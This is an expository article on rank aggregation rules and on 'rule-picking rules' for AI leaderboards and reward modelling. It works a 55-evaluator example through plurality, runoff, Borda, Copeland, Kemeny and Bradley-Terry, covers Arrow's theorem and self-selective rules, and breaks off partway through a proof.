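# Choosing a rank aggregation rule: rule-picking rules in AI evaluation and reward modelling

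## Aggregation rules, and why they disagree on the same data

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same things into one. Elections with ranked ballots are the oldest case, and the two best-known ways of counting those ballots are named after two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. Websites also aggregate rankings when they merge results from several search engines, as do researchers when they turn language models' results on forty tests into one ordering. Most of the many methods have a sensible argument behind them, but they can give different answers on the same data. Anyone who publishes a combined ranking therefore has to choose a method, which is a separate question from which model or candidate is best.

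An *item* is anything that is ranked, such as a language model, a model's response or a policy proposal. An *evaluator* is any source of a ranking, such as a person, a benchmark task that ranks models by their scores, or an AI system acting as a judge. The *profile* is the full set of rankings from all the evaluators, and an *aggregation rule* is a function that turns any profile into one overall ranking. In its formal set-up, *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) has evaluators submit strict rankings but allows the rule to return ties. The rule needs to allow ties because, if one of two evaluators prefers X to Y and the other prefers Y to X, a rule that treats evaluators alike and items alike has no basis for ranking either item higher.

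### The rules

The simplest rules are *positional scoring rules*, which assign a fixed number of points to each position, never fewer for a higher position than for a lower one, and rank items by their total points over all evaluators. *Plurality* ranks items by how many evaluators put them first, and *veto* by how few put them last. The *Borda count* gives an item one point for each item ranked below it, so among m items a first place earns m − 1 points and a last place earns none. Mean win rate, which some benchmark suites report, is the Borda count on another scale. Berker and colleagues scale the points so that a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0. Plurality is then (1, 0, …, 0), veto is (1, …, 1, 0), and Borda descends in equal steps.

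Runoff rules work by elimination. A *top-two runoff* keeps the two items with the most first places and picks the one that a majority prefers. *Instant runoff* removes the item with the fewest first places, transfers each of its votes to that evaluator's highest-ranked remaining item, and repeats this until some item has a majority. Listing the items in reverse order of elimination can then give a full ranking. The names vary between sources, and the American Mathematical Society column *Voting and Elections* uses "instant run-off" for the top-two method.

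Another family of rules counts, for each pair of items, how many evaluators prefer one to the other. An item that a majority prefers to each of the others is the *Condorcet winner*. There may not be one. In the AMS column's example, A beats B by 25 to 14, B beats C by 27 to 12, and C beats A by 26 to 13. Thirteen evaluators with the ranking A B C, fourteen with B C A and twelve with C A B produce these counts, so majority preferences can form a cycle even when each evaluator's ranking is consistent. The *Copeland rule* ranks items by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. It always gives an answer, but here each item wins one contest, so the result is a three-way tie.

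The *Kemeny rule* also works from pairs but needs a measure of how far apart two rankings are. This is usually the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. It equals the number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001, *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*). The distance between A B C and C B A is three, the maximum for three items. Berker and colleagues add half a point to the distance for each pair that either ranking leaves tied, because otherwise a rule could achieve perfect agreement by declaring all items equal.

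Kemeny returns the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the evaluators' rankings. In the 39-evaluator cycle, that ranking is B C A, with a total distance of 50. It overrides the narrowest majority, the one for A over B. Dwork and colleagues show that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four evaluators, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently as the number of items grows. As a fallback, they propose minimising the summed differences in rank, which takes polynomial time and gives a ranking whose total distance is at most twice the optimum. For a handful of items, a computer can find the Kemeny ranking by trying every order.

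The last rule uses the *Bradley-Terry model* from statistics, which gives each item a positive strength π. Item i beats item j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), which is a logistic function of λᵢ − λⱼ, where λ = log π. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The aggregation rule finds the strengths that make the observed comparisons most probable, then sorts the items by strength. This is practical because evaluators don't need to rank every item. Arena, a public website where people vote between the outputs of two anonymous language models, ranks models this way (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*).

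The older rules are also used to rank AI models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry with two elimination rules based on Borda scores and with majority judgment, which ranks models by their median grade.

### Fifty-five evaluators and five winners

Suppose that 55 evaluators rank five models, A to E, and that only six different rankings occur.

| Evaluators | Ranking, best to worst |
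|---|---|
| 18 | A D E C B |
| 12 | B E D C A |
| 10 | C B E D A |
| 9 | D C E B A |
| 4 | E B D C A |
| 2 | E C D B A |

This profile is usually credited to Joseph Malkevitch, a mathematician at York College in New York. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, gave his students a 55-voter, five-choice election, and Malkevitch (2022), in *Making Voting Equitable*, works through the ballots in full. The mathematician John Allen Paulos had already used the example in March 1992, in a Deseret News column, *which demo won depends on method*. He presented it as a Democratic caucus, with Paul Tsongas as A and Bill Clinton as B, and credited William F. Lucas alongside Malkevitch, so Malkevitch may not be its only author.

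Plurality elects A, with 18 first places against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. But the other 37 evaluators all put A last, so in a top-two runoff B beats A by 37 to 18.

Instant runoff takes more rounds. E is eliminated first; four of its evaluators move to B and two to C, which leaves A with 18, B with 16, C with 12 and D with 9. D is eliminated next, and its nine evaluators all rank C second, so C rises to 21. B is now last and is eliminated. Its 16 evaluators all prefer C to A, so C wins by 37 to 18.

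For Borda and the pairwise rules, it helps to tabulate how many evaluators prefer the model in each row to the model in each column.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| **B** | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| **C** | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| **D** | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
| **E** | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

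The row totals are the Borda counts, because an item earns one Borda point each time an evaluator places it above another item, and the total is the same whether those points are added by evaluator or by opponent. D wins the Borda count with 136, but E is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other model head to head, including D by 28 to 27. (Malkevitch's notes print 37 to 18 for E against D, which is an error; the ballots give 28 to 27, as does Paulos's column.) Each of the five models has now won under a method that people seriously advocate.

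The rules disagree even more on the full rankings than on the winners. The ranking E D C B A agrees with the majority on all ten pairs in the table, so no other ranking can have a smaller total distance to the evaluators' rankings. This makes it the Kemeny ranking. Plurality, which sorts by the number of first places, returns the exact reverse, A B C D E.

| Rule | Full ranking | Total Kendall tau distance to the 55 rankings |
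|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A B C D E | 356 |
| Top-two runoff | B A C D E | 337 |
| Instant runoff | C A B D E | 314 |
| Veto | C, D and E tied, then B, then A | 218.5 |
| Borda | D E C B A | 195 |
| Copeland | E D C B A | 194 |
| Kemeny | E D C B A | 194 |

With ten pairs and 55 evaluators, the distances could in principle total 550, and a random order would score 275 on average. Plurality and both runoff rules do worse than that average, and plurality's ranking is the worst of all 120 possible orders. This is only limited evidence against these rules, because Kemeny minimises total Kendall tau distance by definition, and a defender of plurality who thinks only first choices carry reliable information would see no reason to judge rules by it.

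Simpler profiles can also make the rules disagree. *the worst election* (2016) gives an example with thirteen voters and four candidates in which plurality, Borda, instant runoff and the Condorcet criterion each pick a different winner. Only one voter ranks the Condorcet winner first.

### What each rule keeps and what it discards

The rules disagree because they use different summaries of the profile. With five items, a profile is a list of 120 counts, one for each possible order. Plurality uses only the five first-place counts, and veto uses only the five last-place counts. Copeland and Kemeny use the pairwise table, which contains ten independent numbers. Copeland considers only which item wins each pair, so a win by 28 to 27 counts as much as a win by 43 to 12, while Kemeny also uses the margins. Borda can be computed from either the positions or the pairwise table, which partly explains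 why its result is so close to Kemeny's here even though it belongs to the same family as plurality. Instant runoff depends on how many rankings place each remaining item first after each elimination, which can't be determined from the position counts or the pairwise table.

Only six of the 55 evaluators rank Model E first, the fewest for any model, so it comes last under plurality. But all 55 rank it in the top three, so it wins easily under what Malkevitch calls medial voting, which gives a model one point for each top-three place. Model A, by contrast, has 18 first places, 37 last places and nothing in between. Plurality counts only first places, so it ignores the 37 last places. Whether it should ignore them depends on what the rankings are for and how far down the list one trusts the evaluators' judgment, which can't be determined from the profile.

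Even within the positional family, changing the weights can reverse the ranking produced from the same ballots. In an example from WhyDoMath, a teaching site, 23 voters rank three candidates: four vote A B C, five A C B, eight B C A and six C B A. A first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place 0. A is never second, so it scores 9 whatever s is, while B scores 8 + 10s and C scores 6 + 13s. At s = 0, which is plurality, the ranking is A B C. As s rises to 1, the ranking changes to B A C once s exceeds 0.1, to B C A once it exceeds 3/13 (about 0.23), and to C B A once it exceeds 2/3. Borda (s = 0.5) therefore elects B, and veto (s = 1) gives the reverse of plurality's ranking.

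*When Votes Don't Add Up* (Guterman, 2000) reports that the mathematician Donald Saari put the share of possible scenarios in three-way races where aggregation rules disagree at about three-quarters. Evaluators who look at the same items usually share more opinions than a randomly picked profile would suggest, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the rules disagree on real data. It does show that examples like the 55-evaluator one are not rare among possible profiles. A cleverer rule would not remove the problem, because Arrow's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that with three or more items no rule can have every property on a short list of reasonable ones.

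### Why a Bradley-Terry fit is usually a Borda count

When every pair of items has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry orders the items exactly as Borda does, even though it fits a probability model and the other rules only count.

Write cᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j, nᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ + cⱼᵢ for the number of times anyone compared the two, and wᵢ for the total wins of i. Let σ be the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so that the model's probability that i beats j is σ(λᵢ − λⱼ). The log-likelihood of the data is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

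cᵢⱼ log σ(λᵢ − λⱼ).

The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). Differentiating the whole sum with respect to λᵢ therefore gives, for each opponent j, a term cᵢⱼ(1 − σ(λᵢ − λⱼ)) from the wins and a term −cⱼᵢ σ(λᵢ − λⱼ) from the losses. Together these come to cᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼ σ(λᵢ − λⱼ). At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(λᵢ − λⱼ), summing over all j other than i.

In words, the fitted strengths make each item's expected number of wins equal to its actual number of wins. Now let every pair have the same number of comparisons, n. Adding the harmless term for j = i, where σ(0) = ½, turns the equation into

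wᵢ + n/2 = n Σⱼ σ(λᵢ − λⱼ), summing over all j.

The right-hand side is now the same function of an item's strength for every item, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So one item has a higher fitted strength than another exactly when it has more wins. If the comparisons come from complete rankings, each evaluator supplies one comparison per pair, so an item's number of wins is its Borda count and the two rules return the same order.

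The monotonicity step does not depend on the logistic curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that sorting by strength and sorting by summed win probabilities give the same order for any strictly increasing curve, but can give different orders if the curve has flat stretches. In that case, the paper recommends sorting by the sums, which it calls Borda counts. The equality between expected and actual wins, however, holds only for the logistic curve.

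The fitted Bradley-Terry strengths for the 55 rankings are roughly 0.40 for D, 0.37 for E, −0.04 for C, −0.13 for B and −0.58 for A, which is Borda's order. The fit matches the win totals but gets some individual pairs badly wrong. It gives D a 61% chance of beating C, although 78% of the evaluators prefer D, and it makes D a very slight favourite over E, although the majority prefer E. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1963 result of Bühlmann and Huber that explains why. If the win totals are required to carry all the information about strengths in the data, the model that follows is Bradley-Terry. The rule therefore discards information about cycles. If k beat l, l beat m and m beat k, reversing all three results leaves every item with the same number of wins, so the fit doesn't change.

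If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit can pick a different winner even when the evaluators' preferences stay the same. Suppose the data contain k times as many comparisons between D and E as between any other pair, still in the proportion of 27 to 28. D has 109 wins against A, B and C, and E has 106, so D's total is 109 + 27k and E's is 106 + 28k. The two models still face the same opponents equally often, so the one with more wins gets the higher strength. At k = 1 that is D. At k = 3 they tie, and for any larger k the fit puts E first. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, warns that annotation pipelines change the rule the fit implicitly applies when they oversample certain kinds of response, such as longer ones.

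The fit also requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Hamilton and colleagues take this condition from Lester Ford's 1957 work. An item that has never lost violates it, and no fit exists because the likelihood keeps rising as that item's strength goes to infinity. The 55 rankings meet the condition, since even in the most lopsided contest, D against C, 12 evaluators sided with the loser.

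### When the rules have to agree

With two items, every rule above reduces to majority vote. Most of the rules also give the same result for more items if the evaluators agree enough, but the amount of agreement required varies a good deal.

If more than half of the evaluators put the same item first, plurality, both runoff rules, Copeland and Kemeny all put it first, but Borda may not. For example, if three evaluators rank A B C and two rank B C A, A is the first choice of 60%, but B wins under Borda with 7 points to A's 6.

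When every evaluator ranks all m items and a share p of them give the same ranking, Copeland and Kemeny are certain to return that ranking if p exceeds one half, because the majority on every pair follows it. Borda requires a larger share. If X is just above Y in the shared ranking, each evaluator who holds that ranking gives X one point more than Y, but a dissenter who puts Y first and X last gives Y m − 1 points more than X. X is therefore certain to stay ahead only if p > (1 − p)(m − 1), which simplifies to p > (m − 1)/m. That threshold is 80% of the evaluators for five items and 98% for fifty. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal comparisons has the same threshold, provided there is enough dissent for the estimated strengths to be finite.

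Plurality and veto do not recover the full ranking even when the evaluators agree completely. If they all submit the same ranking of five models, plurality puts the right model on top but ties the other four, because no one ranks any of them first, and veto separates only the last model from the rest. Veto shows the same weakness in a small profile from Berker and colleagues' paper, where the evaluators disagree. A third of them rank the items a b c, a third a c b and a third b c a. Plurality gives a clear order of a, then b, then c, but veto returns a three-way tie because each item is ranked last equally often.

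When these thresholds aren't met, how much two rules disagree depends on how close the contests are. In the 55-evaluator profile, Borda and Kemeny disagree about first place, but if just one of the twelve evaluators who rank B E D C A swapped E and D, D would win under Borda, Copeland and Kemeny. No change that small would make any of them agree with plurality, which picks A because it counts only first choices. Eighteen evaluators rank A first, and the other 37 rank it last.

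## What it means to choose a rule, and who may choose it

Whoever chooses among these rules can use another rule to do so. Berker and colleagues define a *rule-picking rule* as a function Z that takes a set F of candidate rules and a profile σ, and returns a subset of F, written Z(F, σ). Ideally the subset contains one rule. If it contains several, a tie-breaking order over F determines which one to use.

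The definition is broad enough to include a function that returns Borda whenever F contains it, regardless of the profile. Another picker returns the candidate rule whose ranking has the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the evaluators' rankings. On the 55-evaluator profile, it returns Borda, with a distance of 195, if F consists of plurality, veto, the two runoff rules and Borda. If F also includes Copeland, it returns Copeland, with a distance of 194. Berker and colleagues propose Aggregation by Consistency, which returns the candidate rule whose outputs on random halves of the evaluators disagree least. All of these pickers take rankings of items as input, so the evaluators don't have to say which rule they prefer.

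Why pick a rule at all, when the aim is a ranking? Berker and colleagues give four reasons:

- A picker supplies a formal justification for rejecting the other rules, some of which would have produced other winners.
- It allows an organiser to lock a rule in for later rounds, so that an incumbent, for example, can't change the rules before running again.
- Different settings may call for different rules, and a picker offers a principled way to match them.
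- Many pickers accept any set of candidates, so researchers can add a new rule to F without changing the method of selection.

The second and fourth reasons conflict, because a rule isn't locked in if a newly added candidate can replace it next year. An organiser can fix Z and let F grow, but that gives some power to whoever nominates the new candidates.

### Is a picker just one more aggregation rule?

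There is an obvious objection to all this. Fix Z and F, feed in a profile, apply whatever rule comes out, and the result is a ranking. The pair is therefore an aggregation rule itself:

f*(σ) = f(σ), where Z(F, σ) = {f}.

Some familiar rules already have this form. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so one could also describe it as a picker that chooses between Copeland and Borda. The smallest-distance picker is equivalent to the Kemeny rule whenever F contains that rule.

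If a set of candidate rules F and a picker Z together form an aggregation rule, Arrow's theorem applies to the combination. The theorem says that, with three or more items, a rule that respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair of items using only the evaluators' preferences on that pair must copy one fixed evaluator, a dictator, on every profile. A picker can therefore avoid a dictator only by failing one of these two conditions. For example, let F contain 55 rules, each of which copies a different evaluator, and let Z pick the rule whose ranking has the smallest total distance from everyone else's. On the 55-evaluator profile, the combination would copy one of the nine evaluators who rank D C E B A. Every rule in F meets both conditions, but the combination must fail the condition about pairs, because it respects unanimity and has no fixed dictator.

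Berker and colleagues concede that Z and F together induce a single aggregation rule, but argue that using a picker has advantages beyond the ranking it outputs. They also work out which properties of the rules in F carry over to this combined rule. If every rule in F puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, the combined rule does too, whatever Z is, because Z always picks a rule from F. The same argument covers unanimity and any other property that constrains a rule's output on one profile at a time.

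It doesn't cover properties that compare a rule's outputs on two profiles, since Z may return different rules on the two. Berker and colleagues give the example of a picker that always returns whichever rule in F ranks a favoured item a highest. Even if every rule in F treats all items alike, the combination favours a.

Monotonicity, the property that moving an item up in some evaluators' rankings never moves it down in the result, can fail in the same way. For example, a contrived picker could use Borda if some item has more than a third of the first places, and plurality otherwise. Both rules are monotone. On the 55-evaluator profile, A has 18 first places, just under a third, so the picker uses plurality and A comes first. If one evaluator moves A from last place to first, A has 19, so the picker switches to Borda and A comes last.

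The objection is weaker when an organiser picks the rule using one profile and applies it to another. Suppose the organiser runs Z on last year's rankings, gets Borda, and uses Borda for the next five years. In those years the evaluators face an ordinary Borda count and cannot change the rule through their rankings. Arrow's theorem still applies to Borda, so using a picker never avoids the theorem. The picker's result can justify accepting one rule's failures over another's, but only on the basis of whatever Z measures.

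### What picks the picker

That moves the disagreement to the choice of Z. Letting the evaluators vote on the rules would require a rule for counting that vote.

In the 55-evaluator profile, this regress never ends if each evaluator judges a rule only by its winner. Five rules elect five different models: plurality elects A, top-two runoff B, instant runoff C, Borda D and Copeland E. The eighteen evaluators who rank the models A D E C B will therefore rank the rules plurality, Borda, Copeland, instant runoff, top-two runoff. The profile over rules is the profile over models with the names changed, and none of the five rules depends on the names. Each rule therefore selects itself. For example, plurality wins under plurality with 18 first places, and Borda wins under Borda with 136 points. A vote on how to vote on the rules would produce the same five-way split, as would every vote above it.

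This deadlock depends on every rule having a different winner. If some rules agree, the regress can converge, meaning that at some level every rule leads to the same item. Suppose ten evaluators rank three items a b c and four rank them b c a. Plurality and Borda elect a, while veto elects b. The ten therefore prefer plurality and Borda to veto, the four prefer veto, and everyone is indifferent between plurality and Borda. Suppose four of the ten break this tie by ranking plurality first, the other six rank Borda first, and the four who prefer veto rank plurality second. When each rule is used to choose among the three, plurality selects Borda, while Borda and veto select plurality. No rule selects itself, but the regress has converged because all three choices lead to a.

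With three items, a very large number of evaluators and every ranking equally likely, plurality, Borda and veto elect three different items about 1.8% of the time. In the other 98.2% of cases, the regress can converge. But real evaluators don't rank at random, and a longer list of rules and items gives more ways for the winners to differ, so it is worth checking for convergence rather than assuming it.

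Koray calls a rule self-selective if it chooses itself when a society that uses it to choose among items also uses it to choose among rival rules. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that among rules that respect unanimity and treat items alike, only dictatorships are universally self-selective, meaning that they choose themselves every time. The proof shows that any such rule would induce rankings that meet Arrow's conditions, so by Arrow's theorem the rule must be dictatorial.

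This is consistent with the example in which five rules all selected themselves, because a universally self-selective rule has to select itself on every profile and against every finite set of rivals. Most of the five fail when the list of rivals is shorter. When plurality's only rival is top-two runoff, the choice is a majority vote, and plurality selects top-two runoff by 37 to 18. Against Copeland alone, Borda selects Copeland by 28 to 27. Copeland passes on this profile because E beats every other model, but it would fail on a majority cycle. Whichever item it elected there, after a tie-break, a majority would prefer some other item, and a rival rule that elected the preferred item would win a majority vote against Copeland. The same argument rules out every rule that follows the majority when there are two options, and Koray's theorem also covers rules that don't.

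A later paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, tries to avoid the result by adding a constitution that excludes inefficient rules. This makes the test easier to pass because a rule is compared with fewer alternatives, but someone still has to write the constitution.

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, set a weaker requirement. Their constitution consists of a voting rule for ordinary business and a possibly different one for changing the constitution. It is *self-stable* if the society, voting under the amendment rule, would keep it. To apply this idea to the 55 evaluators, the table gives, for each rule, the size of the largest group that would gain by switching to one of the other four.

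| Rule in force | Winner | Largest group preferring another rule's winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 37 (any other model) | 67% |
| Top-two runoff | B | 39 (C) | 71% |
| Instant runoff | C | 43 (D) | 78% |
| Borda | D | 28 (E) | 51% |
| Copeland | E | 27 (D) | 49% |

If amendments need a simple majority, only Copeland is self-stable. If they need two-thirds, which is 37 of the 55 evaluators, Borda is self-stable as well, and the evaluators would still replace the other three. This is a better result than the five-way deadlock because it gives a reason to drop plurality and both runoff rules without presupposing any of the five. But it does presuppose an amendment rule that decides between two options by counting votes, which suits Copeland. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If amendments needed unanimity, all five rules would be self-stable, because each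 rule's winner is the first choice of at least six evaluators.

### Who votes for which rule

Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports that specialists at a 2010 workshop in Normandy listed eighteen voting rules and voted on which was best for electing the mayor of their town. They used approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of options and the one with the most approvals wins. Approval voting itself won, with 15 approvals from 22 voters. Instant runoff received 10, Copeland 9, Kemeny 8, the two-round system 6, Borda 4 and plurality none.

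The participants therefore used approval voting to choose approval voting, and it is hard to say how much that matters. Somebody suggested using it, nobody made a counter-proposal, and ranking eighteen rules would have been slow. Laslier recounted the ballots in several ways and got similar orders, but every recount used approval ballots, which can't show how Borda or Copeland would have ranked the rules given the same opinions. The question was also vague, so some participants had a large electorate in mind and others a city council. Still, the specialists agreed more on what to reject than on what to adopt. Approval voting was the only rule that more than half of them approved, and none of them approved plurality.

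A referee suggested that this might be the last "naive" vote on voting rules. The participants had no time to coordinate and no clear front-runner to vote against. They also had no stake in who became mayor, since there were no candidates.

Voters in a real election do have a stake. For *Citizens’ preferences about voting rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2015) ran a website during the 2012 French presidential election where visitors voted for the real candidates under four rules: the official two-round system, a single-round plurality vote, instant runoff and approval voting. Visitors then said which rule they liked most. About 40% of the more than 5,150 participants chose instant runoff, and about a quarter chose the official system. Supporters of the two leading candidates, whom the official system favours, were about 20 percentage points more likely to prefer it, after controls for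 social and demographic differences. Right-wing voters were about 10 points more likely to prefer the two rules that allow a vote for only one candidate.

Berker and colleagues cite this study and a 2020 study by Weber for the claim that in many real cases voters simply prefer the rules that benefit their candidate. "Simply" seems too strong for an effect of 20 points in a sample of people who chose to visit a website about voting rules. Blais and colleagues also discuss evidence on the other side. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, randomly selected citizens spent almost a year learning about electoral systems before recommending one, and the researchers who studied these assemblies found no sign that partisanship affected the result. The assemblies differed from the French website in several ways, including the time for deliberation and the lack of a live contest, so it isn't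 clear which of these explains the different findings.

To choose a rule out of self-interest, people also need to know which rule benefits them. Blais and colleagues doubted that voters could predict who would gain from an unfamiliar system, so they tested only whether people favoured the existing one. The 55 evaluators would know who gains under each rule if someone showed them the table of winners before asking which rule they prefer.

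When the evaluators are benchmark tasks, the people who publish the ranking choose the rule, because tasks have no opinions about rules. The developers of the ranked models have the clearest interest in that choice.

### When the choice is made

Anyone who may choose among the five rules after seeing the 55 rankings can make any of the five models win and defend the choice with a respectable argument. This can happen without bad intentions, if the person finds the argument for Borda slightly more convincing when Borda puts the expected model on top. This is how Berker and colleagues' biased picker behaves, since it returns whichever rule ranks a highest. An outsider who sees only the published ranking and the name of the rule can't tell such a choice from an honest one.

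Choosing a rule before the results exist removes most of this freedom, because only general reasons are available then. A picker that uses the data can't run that early, but the organiser can publish Z, F and the tie-breaking order before collecting any rankings. If Z involves random splits, the organiser should also fix the number of splits and how to draw them.

Publishing Z without F would leave the organiser a lot of room to influence the result. For example, the published method could be a majority vote among the evaluators between two rules, but the organiser could choose those two rules after seeing the profile.

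| Rules on the list | Vote between them | Model elected |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, top-two runoff | 37 to 18 for the runoff | B |
| Top-two runoff, instant runoff | 39 to 16 for instant runoff | C |
| Instant runoff, Borda | 43 to 12 for Borda | D |
| Borda, Copeland | 28 to 27 for Copeland | E |

The organiser can get any of the five models except A elected without changing the ballots or the method of selection. A cannot be elected this way because every other rule's winner beats it.

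Adding a candidate rule can change the result, just as removing one can, even if the new rule elects the same winner as an existing one. If the evaluators use a Borda count to choose among the five rules, Borda beats Copeland by 136 points to 134. Suppose they add Kemeny, which elects E, as Copeland does. Borda's total rises by 27, to 163, because 27 evaluators prefer D to E. Copeland's total rises by one point for each evaluator who ranks it above Kemeny. Since both rules elect E, the outcome gives evaluators no reason to prefer either, but if 30 or more rank Copeland higher, perhaps because it is easier to compute, Copeland reaches at least 164 and E wins.

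Evaluators can also exploit a published picker. Suppose Z returns Copeland when there is a Condorcet winner and plurality when there isn't. On honest rankings, E wins as the Condorcet winner. But six of the eighteen evaluators who rank A D E C B could submit A D B E C instead. B would then beat E by 28 to 27, while E would still beat D and D would still beat B. With no Condorcet winner, the picker would return plurality, and A would win with 18 first places. Neither rule alone would give the eighteen this opportunity. Under Copeland they could never elect A, which loses every head-to-head contest by 37 to 18 whatever they submit, and under plurality A would win on honest rankings.

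Protecting the choice of rule from the organiser conflicts with protecting it from the evaluators. Publishing the picker early constrains the organiser but lets the evaluators see how to influence the choice, and keeping it secret does the reverse. Running a published picker on an earlier round's rankings avoids much of the problem, because this round's evaluators can then affect only the rule for later rounds. However, the earlier round may resemble the current one less than the organiser hopes. When the rankings come from benchmark tasks, the people who write and select the tasks can still manipulate them, and they may have read the same announcement.

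### Reporting only what survives dissent

An organiser who can't justify any one rule could publish a partial ranking, for example by reporting only the comparisons on which all the candidate rules agree. On the 55-evaluator profile, no comparisons would be left, because plurality and Kemeny produce exactly opposite orders.

In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) drop comparisons that too many evaluators disagree with. Their method sorts items into tiers and does not compare items within a tier. If it places X in a higher tier than Y, at most a share τ of the evaluators prefer Y to X, where the dissent parameter τ is at least 0 and below 0.5. Of the tierings that meet this limit, the method returns the one with the most comparisons, which is always unique.

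The algorithm is short. With p evaluators who submit strict rankings, it runs as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever more than τp evaluators prefer X to Y.
2. Put two items in the same tier whenever arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other items.
3. Order the tiers so that all remaining arrows point downwards.

An arrow marks a preference too common to overrule. If arrows run in a circle, any order would overrule one of them, so the items on the circle must share a tier. The 55 rankings give four possible outputs as τ rises.

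| Dissent allowed | Tiers, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 18 of the 55 | All five models together |
| 18 to 25 | B, C, D and E together, then A |
| 26 | D and E together, then C, then B, then A |
| 27 | E, then D, then C, then B, then A |

The first claim to appear on the path is that A, the plurality winner, belongs below everything else, so accepting this claim overrules the fewest people. The claim that E is better than D appears last, which is reasonable because its majority is only 28 to 27. The whole path shows how much dissent we overrule by accepting each claim, which none of the single rankings shows.

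Kadekodi and colleagues prove that if a majority prefers one item to each of the others, that item is alone in the top tier once τ is high enough, and that adding a new item can remove a comparison but never reverse it. In the 39-evaluator cycle, for example, A goes above B if only those two are on the list and τ permits 14 dissenters. Once C is added, the three majorities form a cycle, and the method puts all three items in the same tier at every permitted τ, whereas Kemeny has to overrule one of the majorities to produce a ranking.

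Stopping without a winner isn't always an option. Kadekodi and colleagues accept that an election has to produce a winner, and a laboratory that can release only one of five models is in the same position. The method also still involves choosing a rule. It uses only the pairwise table, so someone who trusts only first choices has as much reason to reject it as to reject Copeland.

Timing is also a problem when choosing τ. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest that in many applications people may want to set τ after seeing all the possible outputs. For example, a funder with money for three proposals could use the smallest τ that puts exactly three in the top tier. That is sensible if the funder has no favourites. But a developer whose model is D would stop at 26 dissenters, where D shares the top tier with E, while a developer whose model is E would allow 27.

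## Choosing a rule by the properties it must have

Before any rankings exist, an organiser can list the properties a rule must have on every profile and keep only the rules that have them all. Social choice theorists call this the axiomatic method, and they call each required property an *axiom*. Eight axioms come up often.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If every evaluator ranks X above Y, so does the result | A model that outscores another on every task finishes above it |
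| Anonymity | Only the rankings matter, not who submitted them | Swapping the rankings of two AI judges changes nothing |
| Neutrality | Renaming the items only renames them in the result | The rule doesn't break ties in favour of the organiser's own model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how each evaluator orders X and Y | Adding a model to a leaderboard never swaps two others |
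| Monotonicity | If the winner moves up in some rankings and nothing else changes, it still wins | A leading model can't lose its lead by improving on one task |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner, if there is one, comes first | A response that beats each alternative with most annotators comes first |
| Reinforcement | If two separate groups reach the same result, merging them keeps it | A model that wins on the coding tasks and on the maths tasks wins the combined suite |
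| Independence of clones | Near-copies of an item, which every evaluator ranks next to it, don't affect how the group fares against other items | A developer gains nothing by entering ten versions of one model |

All the rules described so far are anonymous and neutral, except in how they break ties. Plurality violates unanimity, because it ties any two candidates that nobody ranks first, even if every voter prefers one to the other.

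The 55-evaluator profile shows how easily rules fail some of the other properties. Borda puts D ahead of E by 136 points to 134. If C's developer withdraws it, D keeps 93 points and E keeps 98, so E moves ahead although no evaluator has changed how they rank D against E. Borda also fails independence of clones. If C stays and E's developer enters a slightly weaker copy that every evaluator ranks directly below E, E gains 55 points and D only 27, so E wins by 189 to 163. Under plurality, a copy can instead hurt the original. If a copy of A took nine of A's eighteen first places, B would win with twelve.

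Instant runoff fails monotonicity, because moving the winner up in some rankings can make it lose. C wins on the original rankings but loses if ten evaluators move it up to first place. The ten are all four who submitted E B D C A, four of the twelve with B E D C A, and two of the eighteen with A D E C B. C then has 20 first places instead of 10. E goes out first, then B, whose eight remaining evaluators move to D. D now has 17 first places to A's 16, so A goes out and its 16 evaluators also move to D, which beats C by 33 to 22.

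### Arrow's theorem

Stated exactly, the theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow covers rules that accept every possible profile from a fixed, finite set of two or more evaluators over three or more items, and that always return a complete ranking without cycles, with ties allowed. No such rule has all three of these properties:

- unanimity
- independence of irrelevant alternatives
- non-dictatorship, which means that there is no evaluator whose strict preferences the result copies on every profile.

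The proof is about which groups of evaluators can impose their preferences. A group is decisive if, for any X and Y, the result ranks X above Y whenever every member does.

1. By unanimity, the group of all evaluators is decisive.
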